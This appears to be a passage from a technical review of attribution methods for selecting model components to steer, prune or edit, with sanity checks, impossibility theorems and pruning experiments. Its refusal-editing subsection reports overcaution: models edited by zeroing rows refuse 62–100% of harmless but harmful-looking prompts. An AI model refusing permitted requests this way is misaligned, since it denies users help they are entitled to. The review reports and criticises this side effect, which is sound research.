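One experiment applied this test to probes that use the layers of BERT, an early transformer, to predict whether a film review is positive. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomized copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a version of Pythia-160M with random layers but trained token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after passing through all the random layers they still explained 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers.

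These results suggest that probe-based selectors need an untrained network as a baseline. Li and colleagues compared their heads' probe accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing, but a head in an untrained network might also beat 50%, because the words themselves carry information. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model works out what is true in that head, though the head could still be a good place to steer.

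SAEs raise the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized versions of them. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model described what activates the feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted the activations. In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomized networks were similar. A control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence scored near chance, so the method needs some consistent structure in its input to score well.

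The features themselves differed, however. In the randomized networks, most responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Someone who selects features by how easy they are to describe could therefore end up with many that only detect a word. Those may be enough to suppress a word, but they are less promising for changing something as abstract as honesty.

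Other tests separate trained from random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on the trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. The trained version did much better on most measures that use labeled data, including how well single features predict a concept, but the untrained version scored higher on a test of whether ablating chosen features disrupts only the intended probe. *SAEBench* cautions against comparing different models this way, partly because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy, 84% instead of 94%.

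*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer difference between trained and random networks for a method that looks for features in small groups of activation dimensions, without training an SAE. None of 175 candidate features reached the detection threshold in randomly initialized versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a randomly initialized Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search found nothing in the first two models and, in Mistral, one group of dimensions that responded to unrelated words. Some methods are therefore more prone than others to finding features in random networks, so each method needs its own check.

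### Random features that still edit a model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. A frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above.

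Their editing test measures how well one fact can be changed without altering others. Starting from "Paris is in France", it copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. A learned mask chooses which features to copy, and the score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the rest. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.63 for the frozen encoder.

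The match is less surprising than it looks, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point still has up to 36% of its squared length available for learning, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen decoder is a better test of random directions, and it scored 0.10 to 0.17 points below the trained SAE, which scored 0.72 to 0.74. Even so, learning to choose among 73,728 random directions was enough to achieve much of the editing performance.

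A feature can therefore be useful for control without being one of the model's own units. This is a risk when the goal is explanation, because the edit would have seemed to confirm that the feature was one. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

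An even more flexible intervention can work on an untrained network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a way to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The experimenter learns an invertible map from the network's internal state to new coordinates, copies some coordinates from one input's run into another's, maps the result back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

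The random networks had no structure to find, so the learned map must have supplied it. Most steering is much simpler. Adding one fixed vector to a head's output leaves little room for the intervention to supply structure of its own, and it is reassuring that linear maps failed on random networks. The risk grows with the number of parameters fitted to make the intervention succeed.

### Removal and retraining

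A different weakness of scores based on removal is that blanking out pixels gives a classifier images unlike any in its training data. Its accuracy may fall because the images look strange, even if it never used the removed pixels. To address this, Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from all training and test images, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. By this measure, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

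Retraining also introduces a confound. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and a classifier uses only the first. Removing the first pixel would make this classifier much less accurate, but a retrained classifier would learn to use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate the first pixel unimportant. ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, which does not always show what the original model relied on.

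When the goal is to remove neurons, the effect of removal includes any accuracy lost because the model is left in an unfamiliar internal state. Suppose that accuracy falls by 10 points when a group of neurons is set to zero, by 3 points when they output their averages instead, and by only 1 point after retraining. If the goal were to explain the neurons' importance, there would be no obvious reason to prefer one of these numbers. For removal, a score should predict the 10-point loss if the model will be used with the neurons zeroed and no retraining, and the 1-point loss if it will be retrained first. A selection method that ignores retraining may keep neurons whose function the rest of the model could easily take over.

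The damage from zeroing a part of the model may poorly predict the effect of steering that part. In unlearning, the risk is that retraining restores the deleted knowledge through other parts of the model.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tried to separate the importance of weights from the damage that any deletion causes, without retraining. They zeroed whole rows of weight matrices in language models, where each row produces one output value of a layer. They then measured how much more damage came from deleting a selector's highest-ranked rows than from deleting the same number of its lowest-ranked rows. They argue that the damage common to both deletions cancels, and note that a random ranking gives a difference near zero or below.

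The cancellation works only if zeroing either set of rows causes the same general disruption. Zeroing a row with large typical outputs moves the model further from familiar states than zeroing a row with small ones, so a selector that favors large outputs could owe part of its measured difference to this extra disruption. The objection doesn't matter for pruning, where the damage is real whatever its cause. It also has less force against the second experiment, in which zeroing selected rows made models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones fluently. General disruption alone would be unlikely to produce that behavior.

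### What the impossibility theorems cover

The recourse result mentioned earlier follows from a more general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from scores about the effects of a local change, and it covers all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$, which can be a single point. It is linear if, whenever $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of feature $j$ is the score it would get in $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, both have these properties.

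The question is how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value $x_j$. A user wants to tell two possible behaviors apart, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, for instance rising and falling. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature's range contains an open interval $(L, R)$ that includes $[x_j - \delta, x_j + \delta]$, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of $(L, R)$ outside $[x_j - \delta, x_j + \delta]$.
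2. For each of the two behaviors $g$, the class of possible models contains every function that equals $g(x'_j)$ whenever $x'_j$ is within $\delta$ of $x_j$, regardless of the other features, and that is continuous with two linear pieces elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity here is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behavior, that the test correctly accepts that behavior. (The specificity of an intervention is a different concept.) Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behavior, that the test correctly detects it. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the scores can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

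A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the current value be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f_A(x) = |x - 0.5|, \qquad f_B(x) = 0.5 - |x - 0.5|.$$

Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is zero for both functions. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f_A$ by 0.1 and lowers $f_B$ by 0.1. The score depends only on the function's values at the input and the distant baseline, which don't determine its values anywhere else. For several features, the proof uses a function that depends on only one of them, so that linearity reduces the problem to this case.

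The theorem applies to predicting the effect of a steering push, with the part's activation as the feature and the rest of the model as $f$, if the push is small compared with the distance to the baseline and the user has only scores from integrated gradients or SHAP. Ranking parts by these scores is no more reliable than using the individual scores. In a model that adds up functions like $f_A$ and $f_B$, one for each part, changing the functions' values at the baseline can produce any order of scores without changing the steering effects.

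The theorem doesn't cover several common uses. Integrated gradients along one part's own path gives the exact effect of moving that part all the way to the baseline, as in ablation. In the example, setting $x$ to 0 changes neither output, which matches the score of zero. The method is also exact for a steering push that moves a part exactly to its value on a contrasting input, if that value was the baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which gives the right direction for any particular smooth model if the push is small enough. However, no single size is small enough for every model, because a function can be flat at one point and steep just beyond it.

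The result is about the worst case, and the methods may fail less often on trained networks. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on the baseline the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features up or down by as much as 10% of their range. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise, or whether it would change much at all. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. These experiments changed the input features of small classifiers, so the failure rates may not apply to heads in a language model.

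The paper's fallback is to change the feature many times and look at the output. For ten features, the paper estimates that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive feature more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. A steering selector needs far fewer runs because the size and direction of the push are already known. Trying one push at each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads takes 1,024 runs per prompt, plus one without steering. This gives the correct effect of steering each head alone but doesn't measure how the heads interact.

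### Baselines

The results with integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. Setting all features to their minimum generally worked better than setting them to zero, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know this in advance. This is a serious problem for explanations, because a part's contribution is undefined until someone specifies what the part is compared with.

In selection, the planned change usually determines the right baseline. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5, which is also its average, and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. Its score is 1 with a baseline of zero and 0 with a baseline equal to the average. The first score correctly predicts the effect of deleting the neuron, and the second correctly predicts the effect of fixing its activation at the average. The baseline causes selection errors only if it differs from the value the intervention will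 set.

### Unstable rankings and disagreement between methods

Small changes in how someone runs a method can change its result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tests this for ACDC, a search that goes backward through a model and removes connections that have little effect on the output. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. The results of attribution patching on connections depended on which names appeared in the test sentences, which should not matter for the task.

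Other circuits are stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its circuit search with three random seeds and different subsets of the data. Any two of the circuits shared between 80% and 100% of their combined connections, and circuits of the same size were equally faithful. Instability therefore depends on the method and task. Stability doesn't guarantee quality either, since Eswar and colleagues found that some of the most stable selectors were among the worst at identifying rows that matter.

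Redundancy can let several proposed circuits pass the same test. A standard test ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. If two parts are each enough for the output, as in the capped example, either part alone passes, and so does the pair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because the two parts are interchangeable. Forcing each part on while the other is off does distinguish the three circuits, because both parts would control the output only if the pair were the correct circuit.

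When either of two parts of a model can produce a behavior on its own, a selector may pick a different one on each run. This does no harm if the goal is to switch the behavior on, since either part will work. Removing the behavior requires disabling both, so a selector that finds only one will fail every time. Unstable results can be a useful warning here, because they suggest there is more to remove. A simple precaution is to rerun the selector with different seeds and prompts and test the union of the selected parts.

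Some disagreement between methods also arises because they measure different things. In their comparison of attribution types, Zhang and colleagues describe eight common methods as ways of fitting a simple function to the model around one input, differing only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, while occlusion measures the effect of removing whole features, so the two can disagree even when each measures its own effect correctly. When the intervention is known, it makes sense to choose the method whose changes most resemble it. Disagreement may not matter in practice. Eswar and colleagues' refusal edits worked with rows chosen by either LRP or integrated gradients, although the two sets had little overlap.

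### The error of a straight-line estimate

Gradient scores assume that the output changes in proportion to the push. How much this harms a selector depends on the size of the push. Let $m(z)$ be the behavior as a function of one part's activation, and suppose that its second derivative is at most $K$ in absolute value. Then for a push of size $\Delta$,

$$\left| m(z + \Delta) - m(z) - m'(z)\,\Delta \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K \Delta^2.$$

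Doubling the push doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the possible error. If the same limit applies to every part and the parts' effects add up, the bound of $2ke$ derived earlier means that a choice of $k$ parts loses at most $kK\Delta^2$ compared with the best choice.

The formula also gives the largest push at which a ranking is still safe. If two parts have positive gradients $g_1 > g_2$, the first is certain to have the larger effect as long as

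$$\Delta < \frac{g_1 - g_2}{K}.$$

If two parts have gradients of 0.5 and 0.3 and $K = 0.1$, the gradients are guaranteed to rank them correctly for pushes below 2. At a push of 4, the predicted effects are 2.0 and 1.2, but each may be off by up to 0.8, so the second part may have the larger effect. Steering often uses pushes too large for this guarantee, because small ones change the output too little. The two-step procedure of Kramár and colleagues removes this error for the top candidates if it tests them at the intended strength, but it can't recover a good part that the gradient ranked too low.

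The table below lists these failures and the uses that each one affects.

| Failure | Does it carry over to selection? | Uses affected |
|---|---|---|
| The score barely depends on the weights | Yes, apart from what the architecture and inputs reveal | Any change aimed at something this model learned, especially editing and unlearning |
| Only the sign of the score depends on the weights | Partly; the order by absolute value may still be right | Steering, if it ignores the sign |
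| The method finds similar results in random networks or with random features | It weakens the localization claim, but the selected parts may still work | Unlearning and monitoring; steering much less |
| Removal puts the model in an unfamiliar state | Not if the plan is the same removal without retraining | Steering, and pruning followed by retraining |
| Complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing | Yes in the worst case, for pushes that stay well short of the baseline | Steering by integrated gradients or SHAP; not ablation of a single part to the baseline |
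| The score depends on the baseline | Only if the baseline differs from the value that the intervention puts in place | All uses |
| Rankings vary between runs, or methods disagree | Not if each selected set is sufficient; yes if every redundant part has to go | Unlearning, and pruning meant to remove a behavior |
| The gradient estimate assumes a straight line | Yes, and more so as the change gets larger | Strong steering, and pruning by gradient scores |

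## Evidence from deletion: pruning and zeroing the selected weights

The most direct test of a selector is to delete the parts of the model with the lowest attribution scores and measure how much worse the model gets. Even if the model does well, retraining may have repaired the damage, or the scores may have been right about which layers to prune but no better than chance within each layer.

### Pruning followed by retraining

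Many pruning methods choose which weights to keep and then train the smaller network. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* whether the choice matters. They studied three methods that start this training from the weights' initial random values. SNIP, an early attribution-based selector, scores each weight of an untrained network by how sensitive the loss is to that weight. GraSP also works before training and keeps the weights that best preserve the gradient. The lottery-ticket method trains the full network, keeps the largest weights and resets them to their initial values.

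The researchers ran two checks on three methods for pruning image classifiers. In one, they gave each method scrambled pixels and random labels while it chose which weights to prune, then trained the smaller network on the correct data. In the other, they moved the surviving weights to random positions within their layers, so each layer kept the same number. Neither change lowered the final accuracy for any method.

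Su and colleagues then chose at random which weights to keep, using a simple formula to set the share kept in each layer, with a larger share in the early layers. With 95% of the weights removed from a ResNet32, this reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for SNIP, 91.4% for lottery tickets and 91.8% for GraSP. With 98% removed from a VGG19, random pruning still reached 92.5%, while SNIP averaged 81.4% and lottery tickets fell to 10%, which is chance level. At that sparsity, SNIP and lottery tickets can leave a layer with almost no weights.

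Retraining after pruning can hide a bad selector because the surviving weights relearn the task. The final accuracy then measures what a network of that shape can learn. ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the model, has the same weakness.

One method, learning rate rewinding, passed the checks. It trains the full network, deletes the smallest weights and continues training from the learned values. On the ResNet32 at 95% sparsity, it reached 93.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 92.0% when the first step used only half of the data, and to 91.3% when Su and colleagues shuffled the surviving weights within each layer. But both changes also spoil the learned values from which training continues, so the drop shows that those values are useful and is only weak evidence about whether the method kept the right weights.

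### Zeroing rows without retraining

Eswar and colleagues avoided the problem by not retraining. They compared seven selectors on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the rows of all attention and MLP weight matrices in a single list, which had 1.4 million rows for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They then set a share of the rows to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

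Three of the seven selectors use attribution: LRP, integrated gradients, and a combined ranking that averages the ranks from both. Magnitude uses the average size of a row's weights, and mean activation uses the average size of its output. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. It was designed to score single weights, so its scores are summed over each row. The seventh selector picks rows at random.

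A good selector should have a large validity gap, which is the difference in perplexity between zeroing its highest-ranked and its lowest-ranked rows:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \mathrm{PPL}(\text{highest } k\% \text{ zeroed}) - \mathrm{PPL}(\text{lowest } k\% \text{ zeroed}).$$

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities, which equals the difference in average loss per token.

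| Selector | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | Validity gap | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ranking | 66 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 976,135 | 0.7 |
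| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |

The gap is a poor summary. Guessing uniformly among LLaMA's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so any higher figure means that the deletion destroyed the model, and its exact size means little. LRP has the largest gap only because of the 8.3 million in the third column, which drops to 1.4 million at 35%, below the 1.8 million for integrated gradients. Mean activation has a gap of almost 800,000, even though deleting the rows it ranks lowest leaves the model slightly worse than uniform guessing.

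The results for the lowest-ranked rows matter most for pruning, and the attribution methods clearly did best there. With 30% of rows removed, they kept perplexity between 66 and 993 on all five models, while no other selector kept it below 48,000. On two of the models, Wanda's lowest-ranked rows were more important than its highest-ranked ones.

However, models with lower perplexity were not always useful. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 67.1%. After the 30% deletion, it averaged 38.3% with integrated gradients but only 29.2% with LRP, slightly below the 31.6% for random deletion. Even after the 10% deletion, it averaged 32.5% with LRP, compared with 58.4% with integrated gradients.

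The best selector also depended on the fraction of rows deleted. On Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows that Wanda or mean activation scored lowest changed neither perplexity nor accuracy, while zeroing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised perplexity from 19 to 57. The rows chosen by Wanda and mean activation probably had outputs close to zero, which mean activation detects directly. At 15%, perplexity rose to 15,100 with Wanda, 680 with mean activation and only 69 with integrated gradients.

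### The right layers or the right rows

Part of the attribution methods' advantage came from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues compared the rows each method chose with a layer-matched control of random rows. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 98 for the rows chosen by integrated gradients and 1,301 for random rows from the same layers. For LRP, it was 830 for the chosen rows and 459 for the random ones.

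LRP therefore did worse than chance at choosing rows within a layer. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with 649 for the control and 724 for LRP. The paper compares both controls with the combined ranking's 66 and concludes that depth alone does not explain the result. That conclusion holds for the combined ranking and integrated gradients, but not for LRP.

Random deletion across the whole model gives a log perplexity of 13.5. Deleting the same number of rows from each layer as integrated gradients does, but choosing them at random, lowers it to 7.2. Deleting the rows that integrated gradients selects lowers it to 4.6, so the choice of layers accounts for about 70% of the reduction in log perplexity. For LRP, the choice of layers lowers log perplexity from 13.5 to 6.1, but the choice of rows raises it to 6.7.

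It is unclear why LRP's rows were worse than random ones, though the cause may be redundancy of the kind in the capped example. A pruning method will look better at picking weights than it is if it is compared only with deletion spread at random over the whole model. Su and colleagues' random networks performed well for a similar reason, because they kept suitable numbers of weights in each layer.

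*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* removes this advantage by deleting the same fraction of neurons from every layer. Its method still outperformed other pruning criteria in most cases, so its scores must have distinguished between neurons within a layer.

### Stable rankings that pick bad rows

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two selectors with the most stable rankings were far worse at finding dispensable rows than the two less stable ones. Rank stability, meaning how little a selector's ranking changes when it runs on different data, is a common way to judge selectors because it takes fewer runs to measure than deletion tests do. Eswar and colleagues measured it by comparing each selector's scores from 8 text samples with its scores from 128. The rank correlations were 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, the two worse selectors, and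 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP, the two better ones.

Wanda's ranking is stable because its score depends on the weights, which are fixed, and on the typical size of each input, which hardly varies from one text to another. The score doesn't take into account how a row affects the model's output. Stability alone doesn't show that a ranking is faithful, since ranking the rows by their position in the file would also be perfectly stable. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda tended to give low ranks to the rows that integrated gradients ranked highly, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.58.

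Attribution scores do depend on the output, so they change more with the text. Replacing Wikipedia text with general web text considerably changed which rows LRP selected for the 30% deletion. Of the rows that appeared in either selection, 65% appeared in both. Yet perplexity was 732 after deleting one selection and 830 after deleting the other. Much of the change in selection seems to come from swapping rows that matter about equally little.

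Integrated gradients was more stable than LRP and selected better rows, so a less stable score is not necessarily a better one. Stability measures how much a score depends on the sample of text, and a score that does not vary with the sample can still measure the wrong thing.

### Deleting weights to change behavior

Deletion can also change what a model does. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to score the individual weights of Llama and OPT models. They averaged each weight's score over a set of reference texts and deleted the lowest-scoring weights. When the reference texts are general, this compresses the model, and they report large reductions with little loss in performance. When the texts are all examples of a single task, the remaining weights form a circuit for that task.

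To remove toxic output, Hatefi and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered for toxic text and for ordinary text, then deleted those that mattered mainly for toxic text. The comparison is necessary because many of the weights that help produce toxic text also help produce any other text. The same attribution method can thus select weights to keep or weights to delete, depending on the texts used for scoring.

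Eswar and colleagues used a similar contrast to make models refuse harmful requests. They computed the margin, at the end of the prompt, between the logits of tokens that begin a refusal and those of tokens that begin a compliant answer. (The paper's text uses the highest logit in each group, while its algorithm uses the average.) They then used an attribution method to give each row $i$ a signed score for its contribution to this margin. Rows with negative scores push the model toward complying.

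Let $I_i$ be the average strength of that push, counting positive scores as zero, and let $r$ convert a value into a percentile rank between 0 and 1 within the row's layer. The selection score is

$$S_i = r(I_i^{\text{harmful}}) - r(I_i^{\text{benign}}) - \lambda\, r(I_i^{\text{text}}),$$

where $I_i^{\text{text}}$ is the row's importance for predicting ordinary text. The edit zeroes the rows with the highest $S_i$.

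For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and a row ranks at 0.9 on harmful prompts, 0.2 on benign ones and 0.4 on ordinary text. Its score is $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.5$. A row with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same three sets also promotes compliance, but it scores −0.35 because zeroing it would affect benign requests and damage the model's language.

The researchers tested this in five categories of harmful request, with 500 harmful prompts and 500 similar but harmless ones. The table shows the LRP edits of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with layer-matched random rows as the control. Over-refusal is the share of prompts the model refuses on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The unedited model refuses about 30% of these. The last column gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which the unedited model scores 51%.

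| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows (mean of 3) | Over-refusal | Math accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 78% | −22 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 88% | −32 |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 68% | −28 |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 62% | −51 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 68% | −51 |

The LRP rows produced far more refusals than the random ones in every category. The edited models refused less than 5% of the harmless prompts from the same dataset. However, the over-refusal results suggest that the edits made the model refuse anything that looks dangerous. After the crime edit, the model refused 88% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, close to its 93% refusal rate on harmful prompts. The corresponding edit of Qwen3-8B raised over-refusal from 60% to 100%.

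The medical and legal edits were much more destructive. Zeroing 10% of the rows reduced math accuracy to zero and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68% to about 23%, which is no better than guessing. Edits that do this much damage hardly count as successful control, regardless of how often the model refuses.

### Whether the comparison was fair

For each edit, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the share of rows. Among the combinations that kept perplexity at or below 100 and refusals of the matched harmless prompts at or below 10%, they chose the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. They used the same refusal rates to choose the settings and to report the results, so the reported rates are somewhat too high.

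This bias is small compared with the measured differences. If all 36 combinations had a true refusal rate of 80%, sampling noise on 500 prompts would, on average, make the best one look about 4 points better than it really was. The difference from the control was 54 points for hate.

The unequal treatment of the control is a bigger problem. The random control used the number of rows that worked best for LRP, without a separate search. It also lacked the $\lambda$ term, which protects rows that matter for ordinary text. Without that term, even LRP's edit severely damaged the model's language ability.

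A random edit may therefore produce few refusals because it breaks the model. The paper doesn't report perplexity for the layer-matched controls, but with the ordinary random selector, zeroing 2% of the rows lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 25%, the level of guessing. The controls for hate and crime also zeroed 2% of the rows, and those for medical and legal requests zeroed 10%. A model in that state may produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. The differences for medical and legal requests, though the largest in the table, are therefore the weakest evidence that LRP found rows specific to refusal.

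Two other comparisons are more convincing. The edit for adult content zeroed only 1% of the rows, which does less general damage, but the difference was still 45 points. Mean activation also provides a control for damage, because its edits left perplexity at 13, the same as LRP's edits for hate, crime and adult content. Zeroing the rows it selected lowered refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, while zeroing LRP's raised them to over 80%, so the choice of rows determined whether refusals rose or fell.

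The test also used only three random controls per category, so the lowest possible p-value in each category is $p = (1 + 0)/(3 + 1) = 0.25$. The differences for hate, crime and adult content are large enough that more controls would probably confirm them, but the test covered only LRP on one model. A stricter test would subtract the same protection term from random scores, search the same 36 settings and report perplexity.

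Finally, a single classifier judged whether each response was a refusal, and it is sensitive to typical refusal phrases. The selection score also targets the opening words of a refusal, so the edited model may have learned only to begin its responses like refusals. The hate and crime edits raised the refusal rate to between 76% and 98% on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. But the same classifier scored those responses, so this result does not rule out that possibility.

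### Different rows with the same effect

Integrated gradients worked about as well as LRP. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it raised refusals to 84% for both hate and crime. It did better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, while on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in five of ten. A test on one model therefore cannot show which attribution method will choose better targets in another.

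The two methods selected mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared each method's top 1% and found that the rows on both lists made up 3% to 6% of all the rows on either list, which means that each method shared 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. For two random lists of that size, the first figure would be about 0.5%, so the overlap is low but well above chance.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, in the sense that many different sets of deletions can produce it. This redundancy is in the possible edits, and it doesn't imply that the model has backup copies of whatever makes it comply. If it did, deleting only one set would not have been enough. Deleting either set worked, so compliance seems to depend on both.

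This could happen in at least two ways. The rows might be successive steps in one process, so that removing either step stops the process. This would fit LLaMA-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients selected mostly early and middle layers and LRP mostly middle and late ones. Alternatively, many rows might each add a little support for complying, so that removing enough of them makes the model refuse. In both cases, an attribution can lead to an effective edit even if the rows it selects are not the only ones involved.

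### Accurate scores for the wrong tokens

Deletion experiments also show how much the choice of output to score matters. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a method that masks one attention head at a time, measures the drop in the model's performance on reasoning problems, and uses the results to decide which weights to prune. These scores come from direct interventions, so they avoid the errors of gradient estimates.

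*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compares two ways of scoring heads in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both replace a head's output with its average and measure the increase in loss, one on the final answer's tokens and the other on the reasoning tokens. The reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it formally, so the model can copy it, and the loss on the answer tokens is close to zero. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single head held 97% of the total importance.

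In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the lowest-scoring 40 or 44 of 336 heads were pruned without retraining. Pruning by answer scores left accuracy on GSM8K 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning by reasoning scores. In two models with 7 billion parameters, it left accuracy 1.1 points higher in one and 20.5 points lower in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

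Mishra attributes the failure mainly to the near-zero loss, but a control in the same study points to a broader cause. Removing the reasoning from the prompt makes the answer hard to predict, so its loss is no longer close to zero. Scores from this version selected heads just as badly, with drops of 27.6 and 35.9 points. Even when the answer tokens carry a strong signal, a head's effect on them is evidently a poor guide to whether the model needs that head to write correct reasoning. All of these scores satisfied the effect claim because they measured effects directly, but only the reasoning scores measured an effect relevant to the task.

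The study also casts doubt on how finely attribution can locate importance. Deleting one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, less than the measurement error of about 0.0001. Scores became reproducible only for groups of around 100 neurons. In 45 of 50 such groups, deleting the whole group raised the loss, even though the effects of deleting each neuron alone added up to a decrease. Mishra takes this as evidence that the neurons' effects cancel, but the sum of 100 such small measurements may be mostly measurement error.

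### Learning the scores from the intervention

Instead of scoring each part and hoping that the ranking works for a whole set, researchers can train the scores on the results of intervening on sets. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with a score $s_i$ of zero for every part. At each training step they draw a random number $k$ of parts to keep, and turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$:

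$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

The constant $c_k$ is set so that the sum has the required value. The model then runs with each activation replaced by the mixture $\alpha_i z_i + (1 - \alpha_i) z_{i,\text{contrast}}$, where $z_i is the value the part computes in this run. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to improve the output. Because $k$ varies, the method learns one ranking that has to work for sets of every size.

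The method is closely related to gradient attribution. The first update equals the gradient times the difference in activation, computed in the partly masked model. Averaging this update over $k$ gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the ranking for interactions that the gradient scores miss.

Arora and colleagues tested the rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of the model, replaces the activations of all the others with those from a contrasting input, and compares the resulting logit gap with that of the intact model. Their method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

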